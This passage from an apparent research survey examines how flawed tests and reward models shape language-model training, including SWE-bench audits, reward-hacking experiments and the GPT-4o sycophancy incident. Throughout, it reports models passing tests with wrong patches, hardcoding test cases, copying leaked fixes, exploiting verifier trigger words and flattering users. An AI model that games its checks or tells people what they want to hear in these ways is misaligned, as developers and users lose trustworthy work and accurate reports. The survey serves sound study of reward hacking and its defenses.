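Passing patches were much more likely than failing ones to have a correct core function, but about as likely to have the other problems. This is weak evidence because only four patches passed, but it is what one would expect if tests measure one quality and carry little information about the rest. METR estimated that the passing patches needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task.

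In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 original human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scores 50%.

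The models' scores were 35 points lower under maintainers' review than under the tests before the adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. With the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but they also found patches that broke other code or didn't resolve the issue. These are failures on unchecked inputs that the tests should ideally have caught.

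The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The comparison also includes no models newer than 2025.

### Whether training causes the shortfall

Both studies compare finished models, so they show only that tests miss problems that reviewers notice, not that training on tests made the code worse. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without a test-based reward and have maintainers review the code each copy writes.

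METR found that the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which heavy optimization for tests makes every unscored quality as bad as it can be. If that were true, newer models should write code that passes more tests but is harder to read. Maintainers' approvals also rose over time, perhaps more slowly than test scores, although that trend disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period. Code quality may have improved because Anthropic rewarded readable code directly, or because good structure helps a model pass difficult tests.

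GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, but maintainers rejected GPT-5's patches for poor code quality much more often. Models with nearly equal test scores can therefore differ widely in code quality, as maintainers judge it.

### Security

Security depends partly on how software handles inputs that its tests don't cover, because attackers look for requests that nobody tested. Several of the wrong fixes in Rajan's audit introduced security flaws of this kind. In the SWE-smith data, a patch to a login service removed the requirement for an encrypted connection and a check on how requests are signed. In the other model's training data, a patch set a cookie on every subdomain of a website even when the developer had chosen the option that forbids this. Both patches passed their tests and became training examples.

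Rajan's attacker found a third case on a newer benchmark. The task was to add an option that rejects dangerous arguments to a program, and a patch passed the tests by rejecting only the two arguments that appeared in them.

These cases show that insecure code can earn a full reward, but not how often it does. Rajan counted patches that failed to do what the issue asked, so a patch that resolved its issue but introduced a vulnerability elsewhere would be counted only if a probe happened to reach the vulnerability. Comparing a patch with the reference patch cannot reveal a weakness that both share. METR's reviewers had no separate category for security either.

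Developers can turn many security requirements into tests, for example by sending an unencrypted request and checking that the service refuses it. This makes security easier to add to a verifier than readability. But someone has to anticipate each attack, and a developer who writes tests to confirm a bug fix usually has no reason to do that.

### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites also reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of 138 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is presumably lower among the remaining tasks, since OpenAI audited the ones where such faults were most likely to show.

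METR's maintainers found far fewer false negatives. They reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and would have accepted a patch for only one. The two findings are compatible, because a test that would reject some correct solutions can still be right to reject a bad patch.

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers then reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks.

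Some tests required details that the prompt never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing the feature. Some prompts left out requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer, or pointed toward the wrong behavior. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passed. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the rate in the agents' review.

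The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months before. That is about 587 tasks, but the engineers had labeled all but 482 "broken", so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Low coverage explains some of these passes. Where a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, a model could pass by guessing the detail, or by remembering or finding the public fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from an index because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

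In training, an overly strict test would favor responses that happen to match the details of the reference patch. The problem is worse if that patch has leaked, because an agent that copies it passes while one that solves the problem its own way fails.

### Writing better tests

One possible remedy for a loose suite is to have a language model write more tests. Rajan tried this on hackable tasks from the audit, asking a model for tests that would fail on a known wrong patch. Each new test first had to pass on the reference patch, but of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch.

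The failures that Rajan examined had simple causes. One test expected Django's `escape()` function, which encodes special characters, to decode them. Another supplied the same argument twice, which Python doesn't allow. If a developer added such tests to a training environment without checking them, correct patches would fail, and false negatives would replace the false positives that the tests were meant to remove.

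Asking a second model to check the new tests didn't solve the problem. Rajan had a language model judge whether each test would block the wrong patch it was meant to block. Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's positive verdicts, and 31 of those were correct. When the judge was given tests that hadn't first been run on the reference patch, it rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

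Running a new test is a better check, since a useful one must pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one. In the latest version of the audit, Rajan accepted only tests that met both conditions when run. Two searches, the second larger than the first, produced a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. For the other 34, none of the model's tests met both conditions.

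Such a test is certain to block one known patch but may not block the next. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then ran an attacker on 100 tasks from the new version, giving it one attempt at each with the tests visible and one with them hidden. The attacker found wrong patches that passed on 23 of the tasks. One of these patches was meant to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

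## Training on test suites that accept wrong programs

A loose test suite harms training only if the policy writes wrong programs that pass and then learns to write more of them. Rajan's audits measured what test suites accept. To measure the effect on a model, Rajan suggested comparing training on loose tests with training on repaired ones, keeping everything else equal. Zhang (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

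### Three tests or a hundred

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+ supplies about 105 extra, automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 exercises with GRPO for 400 steps. In five runs, the model was rewarded for passing the original tests, and in five matching runs, for passing the extra tests instead. Zhang then scored all ten models on 292 other exercises, using the extra tests.

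Zhang preregistered the main questions, writing down the analysis and decision thresholds before collecting the results, so those findings are confirmatory. The other findings are exploratory because Zhang chose or interpreted the analysis after seeing data, which makes them more likely to reflect chance.

| Measurement | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training reward under the original tests | 8.37 points | Exploratory |
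| Loss in held-out score after training on the original tests | 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75 | Confirmatory |
| Share of rewarded programs that fail the extra tests | 14.5% in the first quarter of training, 15.2% in the last | Confirmatory |
| Share of those programs with real bugs | 47.57% (interval 36.4% to 60.5%) | Exploratory |
| Loss on held-out exercises with loose original tests | 1.60 points | Exploratory |

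The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but training on them instead of the other suite barely lowered scores on new exercises. Zhang had decided beforehand to count a loss below 1.5 points as harmless, and the 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points. But training on either suite raised the held-out MBPP score by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a quarter of the gain.

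Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found real bugs in about half. In the other cases, an extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the exercise didn't allow, assumed a different convention, or ran out of time. The estimated share with real bugs started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. When Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%, although Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

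The loss of 1.60 points on exercises with loose tests did not replicate. The DeepSeek model scored 1.39 points higher on such exercises after training on the original tests.

### Why the wrong programs did not spread

Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps in a preregistered follow-up, and again found no growth in the wrong programs' share of the reward. The DeepSeek runs would probably have revealed a rise of about half a point per 100 steps, or about four points over the whole run. The Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

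The models could already write these wrong programs before training. Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 recurring errors and applied the same filter, keeping programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in these samples as after training. Zhang concludes that the loose tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach new ones.

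GRPO gives right and wrong programs the same advantage if both pass, so it favors wrong programs over right ones only when every passing program in a group is wrong. This happened in 11.9% of the Qwen model's groups that had at least one pass. That seems like enough to reinforce some errors, but each error had few chances to be reinforced. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 responses per run, or 800 groups of eight, so each of the 250 exercises came up only about three times. A wrong program that passes one exercise usually gets no reward on the next. Each exercise came up about six times in the 800-step runs, which is still too few to tell what happens when a developer repeats the same tasks much more often.

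The experiment also provides little evidence about larger models or longer programs. Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tasks of MBPP length.

### Looser tests and longer tasks

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to repair software. The researchers had an AI agent write plausible wrong patches for 17,861 tasks and run the tests on them. On 5,351 tasks, a wrong patch earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these and trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger ones.

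After 200 steps, the copy trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The copy trained with weaker tests never exceeded 55.5% in the first 350 steps, although it appeared to be learning faster. By step 250, all eight of its attempts had passed on 40.9% of its training tasks, compared with 29.0% for the other copy.

Every task in this comparison had tests that a known wrong patch could pass, whereas Zhang's initial audit found loose tests for only 77 of 250 exercises. The training software also dropped any task on which all eight attempts passed. Loose tests could cause a task to be dropped before the model had learned to solve it, so part of the loss may come from missed practice rather than from learning wrong fixes. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for most of their comparisons, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

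*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) also reports better results on programming problems after training with improved tests, but the two runs used different software to execute the code as well as different tests. Adding tests doesn't always help. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests to work with, then evaluated them on hidden ones. When the researchers added harder visible tests to a task that involved a C compiler, the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 25 percentage points. They attribute this to the agent's difficulty meeting conflicting demands in tightly connected code. The experiment changed the tests the agent could see while working, not a training reward.

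### Random errors and the factor J

Much of the theory of verifier errors assumes the errors are random. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some feature of the response, such as a word or a format, so a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. Zhang's false positives are systematic because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time.

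For random errors, let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a wrong response passes and $\rho^-$ the chance that a right one fails. A right response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the policy can learn to prefer right answers only from $J$, the verifier's pass rate for right responses minus its pass rate for wrong ones. If a verifier passes 20% of wrong responses and fails 10% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7 and the learning signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact when GRPO only subtracts the average, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

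*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training under such errors mathematically. If $J$ is positive, wrong responses die out, although more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing. If $J$ is negative, meaning the verifier is worse than chance, wrong responses take over.

Experiments partly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final mathematics score by only a few points, from 75.85% to 72.02%. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%, even though $J$ was 0.4. The type of error also matters. On code tasks, models scored 20.8 with a clean verifier. With $J$ at 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

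### Errors that a policy can trigger

The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues show where $J$ stops being useful. The table gives two models' final accuracy on new sums. Before training, the Qwen model scored 20.6% and the OLMo model 16.2%.

| Verifier | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
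| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The "python" verifier never rejects a right answer, so $\rho^-$ is zero and $J$ can't fall below zero. According to the theory of random errors, accuracy therefore shouldn't collapse, but it fell almost to zero. The theory fails because it treats the error rates as fixed. Suppose 5% of a model's wrong answers contain the word at first, so $J$ is 0.95. Once the model writes the word every time, all its wrong answers pass and $J$ is zero. By then the model is also writing code with the word instead of doing the arithmetic.

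To predict which phrases do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues define a phrase's conditional advantage as the average advantage, calculated from the true reward, of the responses that contain it. A negative value means these responses tend to be worse than the others in their group. They then trained one model for each of 51 three-token phrases, using a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase.

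Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. Rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of initial responses, led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and its true reward fell to 0.02. Phrases with a positive advantage usually caused a plateau. With "to the result", the model kept adding correctly but stopped improving at 0.68. Less common phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm. A model whose verifier accepted "let me verify" didn't learn to use the phrase and reached 0.89.

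A verifier that starts with fewer errors can also produce a less accurate model. One verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct sum, and model accuracy leveled off. When the researchers accepted only answers on one side of the sum, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but model accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

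How often the verifier rewards the trick still matters. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, neither model exploited it, and both learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but this measure uses the true reward and doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier rewards the trick. A simpler explanation is that a model that always used the trick would get an average reward of about 0.5, while one that learned arithmetic could get about 0.9. This doesn't fully explain why the models avoided the trick early on, when they could solve only about a fifth of the sums.

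### When models fail to find an exploit

When Egashira and colleagues started from a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" in its answers to these sums, and the faulty verifier did no harm.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difficulty with coding tasks. The nonprofit built about 750 problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. One kind accepted any program that contained a certain comment, and the prompts included hints that could help a model work out the flaw. The researchers tried many training setups, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless they told the models to look for exploits, hacking developed very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks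 in that run were honest attempts with bugs that the tests had missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find exploits when told to look for them, each finding about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Reinforcement learning did work for Yudelson and Ivanov. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B reliably learned to hack on exploitable coding tasks and continued to do so in environments with a different structure. EleutherAI's earlier failure is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

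These results fit Gupta and Joshi's view that the harm from an error depends on whether a policy can reproduce it. They class Zhang's loose tests as systematic errors that the policy can't turn into reward. However, the evidence in their survey is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

That description doesn't fit Zhang's results very well. The Qwen model wrote wrong programs from the first step and was rewarded for them, but it had no error that worked on many tasks. Egashira and colleagues used 32,000 different sums in a run, and "python" passed on every one, so each success reinforced the same behavior. In Zhang's largest recurring group of errors on one exercise, all 55 programs with real bugs were different.

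*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes between wrong programs that pass because the tests check too little and agents that actively use leaked information, for example by downloading the reference patch. Zhang's experiment includes only the first kind. A habit of searching for leaked answers could be rewarded across many repair tasks, as "python" was across sums.

### When accepted errors grow

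Moya and colleagues give a mathematical condition for wrong responses to take up a growing share of the accepted ones. They divide responses into correct ($G$), wrong but accepted ($H$) and rejected ($N$), and assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. For each group, a vector $s$ gives the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the group's log-probability fastest. If $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, it grows when

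$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if parameter changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because errors influence the update more when they receive more of the reward. Suppose the first term is −0.1 and the squared distance in the second is 0.5. The sum is −0.05 when 10% of accepted responses are wrong, so that percentage falls, and +0.05 when 30% are wrong, so it rises.

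Correct responses can become more common even as $q$ rises, because the policy also gets more responses accepted. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% and $q$ from 30% to 40%, correct responses rise from 35% to 48% of all responses. If $q$ rises by the same amount but acceptance reaches only 55%, they fall to 33%. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout when $q$ started at 10%, rose and then fell when $q$ started at 30%, and fell throughout when $q$ started at 50%.

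This condition suggests another possible reason for Zhang's flat trend. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, so the directions that favored right and wrong programs may have been nearly the same, which would make both terms small. Zhang didn't measure these directions.

Because the training record can't reveal which accepted responses are wrong, a correction based only on the verifier's verdicts can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, as Moya and colleagues also prove. Their audit method, projected audit correction, therefore uses the true labels of a sample of accepted responses. If $g$ is the usual reward gradient and $h$ is the direction that makes the audited errors more likely, the method adds

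$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

to the update, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The negative sign pushes the policy away from the errors. The term in brackets removes any part of $h$ that lies along $g$, so the correction doesn't change how fast total acceptance grows. Any reduction in accepted errors then has to come with an equal gain in correct responses.

In the digit-replacement task, auditing every accepted response raised final accuracy to 97.2%, only two percentage points more than auditing a quarter of them. The mathematical guarantee, however, requires the audits to cover every error the policy produces and the correction to be strong enough to outweigh the reward.

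Egashira and colleagues tried using a correct verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. Using the correct verifier in one step out of ten largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing collapse with "python" required using it in every other step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Checking a verifier before training

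Developers can find some loose tests before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 responses per exercise from each untrained model and calculated what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. In a confirmatory analysis, this fraction predicted on which exercises the Qwen model would later earn reward for programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the exercises that this audit marked as loose, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of these false positives, although some of the repairs would be to the extra tests.

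A sample of 16 responses can easily miss a rare error. If a model makes a mistake once in 100 responses, the sample has only a 15% chance of including it. Training later exposed false positives on 74 exercises that the initial audit had marked as clean. An audit also measures the initial error rate, which did not predict the damage in the arithmetic experiments.

Fuzzing is a way to search for errors that a model may not have made yet. In software testing, it means feeding a program many unusual inputs to find bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to verifiers by generating many kinds of wrong responses and recording which passed. For example, one math response had the correct number somewhere in the text but gave a wrong final answer.

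A deliberately lax math checker that accepted the first number it found passed 83.3% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this rate to 23.3%. Adding a check for contradictions did not lower it further, but stricter number matching lowered it to zero. For code, a verifier that accepted printed text as evidence of success passed 55% of wrong programs. The rate fell to 26% when the verifier checked returned values, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests.

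Ray also tested existing software. The widely available checker `math-verify` passed 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text without a proper final answer. An alternative based on the algebra library SymPy passed none, but it could read only 76 of 100 responses, while `math-verify` could read 90. A tool for checking structured data also passed no wrong responses, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless we also know how many responses the checker can read.

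These were small, artificial tasks, and Ray both wrote the faulty checkers and defined the kinds of error to look for. Fuzzing also can't show how often a particular policy would produce an error. It works best alongside an audit of the policy's own responses, which finds common errors but can miss rare ones.

Developers could also ask a language model to read the programs that pass. In an exploratory test, Zhang gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro correct programs and wrong ones that had passed the original tests. When small models had written the programs, it rated a randomly chosen correct program above a wrong one about 89% of the time. For programs it had written itself, the figure fell to 62%, where 50% is chance. A comparison with a second judge on the same programs found no clear sign that the drop came from the model judging its own work. The stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. If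 so, this kind of check would work least well on the strongest policies, which are also the ones that most need it.

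## Preference reward models and errors on many qualities

A judge that reads a whole response can notice faults that no test covers, and a learned reward model applies that kind of judgment at every step of training. The common view is that this breadth comes with a small error on every quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training amplifies any surface traits, such as length or a deferential tone, that raise the score more easily than real quality does. That argument doesn't establish how large the errors are, whether every quality has one, or whether a policy exploits them all.

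### A simulated human judge

Tracking how much people like a policy's responses throughout training takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized for a proxy's score and recorded how the gold reward changed.

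They did this in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. These curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

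$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain erodes, with separate values for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

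Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score eroded more slowly. In reinforcement learning this accounted for almost all of the benefit of a larger reward model, because $\alpha$ hardly depended on size. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises the peak score by about a third. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. DeepSeek stopped early by limiting preference rewards to 400 steps.

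The fall in the gold score is hard to explain if the proxy is only slightly wrong about everything. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. If $X$ is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, this is 0.8 points. A fifth of the apparent gain is then illusory, but optimization never makes the responses worse. The gold score fell, so the errors can't all have been this mild. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout that data but stop being better at lengths it never included.

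### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score, the reinforcement learning curve fit well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-$n$, fit about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seem better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

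The original law also had no formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain that a developer can achieve grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. If $K$ is much larger than $\log M$, the policy risks exploiting the proxy. If it is much smaller, some of the data goes to waste. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ from about 7 to 14, so the developer can let the policy drift about twice as far, but the gain rises by only about 41%.

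These experiments track one overall score, so they can't show which qualities a policy exploits. The two that use a gold model also treat its score as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of error, the difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

That second kind of error appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. This is called sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

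OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

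A small change in the weights given to reward signals can determine whether training reinforces flattery. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the candid reply leads by 0.1 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, so training reinforces flattery even though the thumbs signal is no more wrong than before.

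OpenAI's checks before release were broad, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. However, the metrics in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a flawed behavior that users liked would raise both the test results and the new reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

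The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a launch.

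Neither post compares training runs with and without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed to the problem is uncertain, and OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. Still, the incident doesn't look like slight exploitation of every quality, because one quality changed enough for users to notice within days, while the evaluations of math, coding and general chat showed no problem.

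### Length, style and certainty

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on several known biases in preference data, including sycophancy. Agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people choose. People also tend to choose longer responses. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, a language model that follows the rule of preferring the longer response matches 57.1% of users' choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a skew is fairly small, but training can greatly amplify it.

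The size of a reward model's error varies from case to case. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers about why leaves change color in autumn. The true answer is short and plain, while the false one is long, has bold text and claims that scientists have discovered an "autumn hormone". A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer only 0.016 higher, which is a predicted preference of 50.4% for it. GRPO could turn even this gap into a full-sized advantage, as with the in-place sort in the median example.

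Other errors are large on average. The benchmark RM-Bench includes pairs in which the better response is more elaborately formatted than the worse one and pairs in which it is plainer. The table shows how often reward models scored the better response higher.

| Reward model | Better response is more stylish | Better response is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 87% | 46% |
| INF, 70 billion parameters | 93% | 52% |
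| FsfairX, 7 billion parameters | 88% | 50% |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 82% | 60% |
| FsfairX with the estimated effect of length removed | 60% | 80% |

When style favored the worse response, all three uncorrected models did about as well as chance, including one that led a general leaderboard. The correction in the last row reversed the bias. FsfairX's overall benchmark accuracy was 71.3% both before and after the correction, so someone who looked only at that figure would have missed the change.

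Shinoda and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by resetting the neurons most closely associated with length, bold text, exclamation marks and other surface features. This had little effect on FsfairX's performance on RM-Bench, but policies trained on preferences from the edited reward models improved on most of the benchmarks the team used.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that, among five reward models, some were biased toward long answers and others toward short ones. They compared a wrong answer to a grade-school math problem with a correct one of about 170 or 480 words. An older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did worse when it was long.

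All five models also penalized uncertainty. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. If both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and hedging by removing a single direction from the network's internal activations. This method was less effective against sycophancy and sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles.

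### A penalty that shortened answers and lowered accuracy

A developer who notices one of these biases will usually try to correct it. Lamparth and colleagues tested what a correction for length does to the rest of a policy's behavior. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using one of the five reward models above, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They changed its score $R_{\text{RM}}$ to

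$$R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. With $\lambda = 8$, every 100 tokens cost 8 points. They ran 600 training steps with each of three settings, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. The training prompts were general requests from a dataset called UltraFeedback.

The evaluation used multiple-choice factual questions from MMLU and open-ended ones from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the policy also output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

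| Measurement | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

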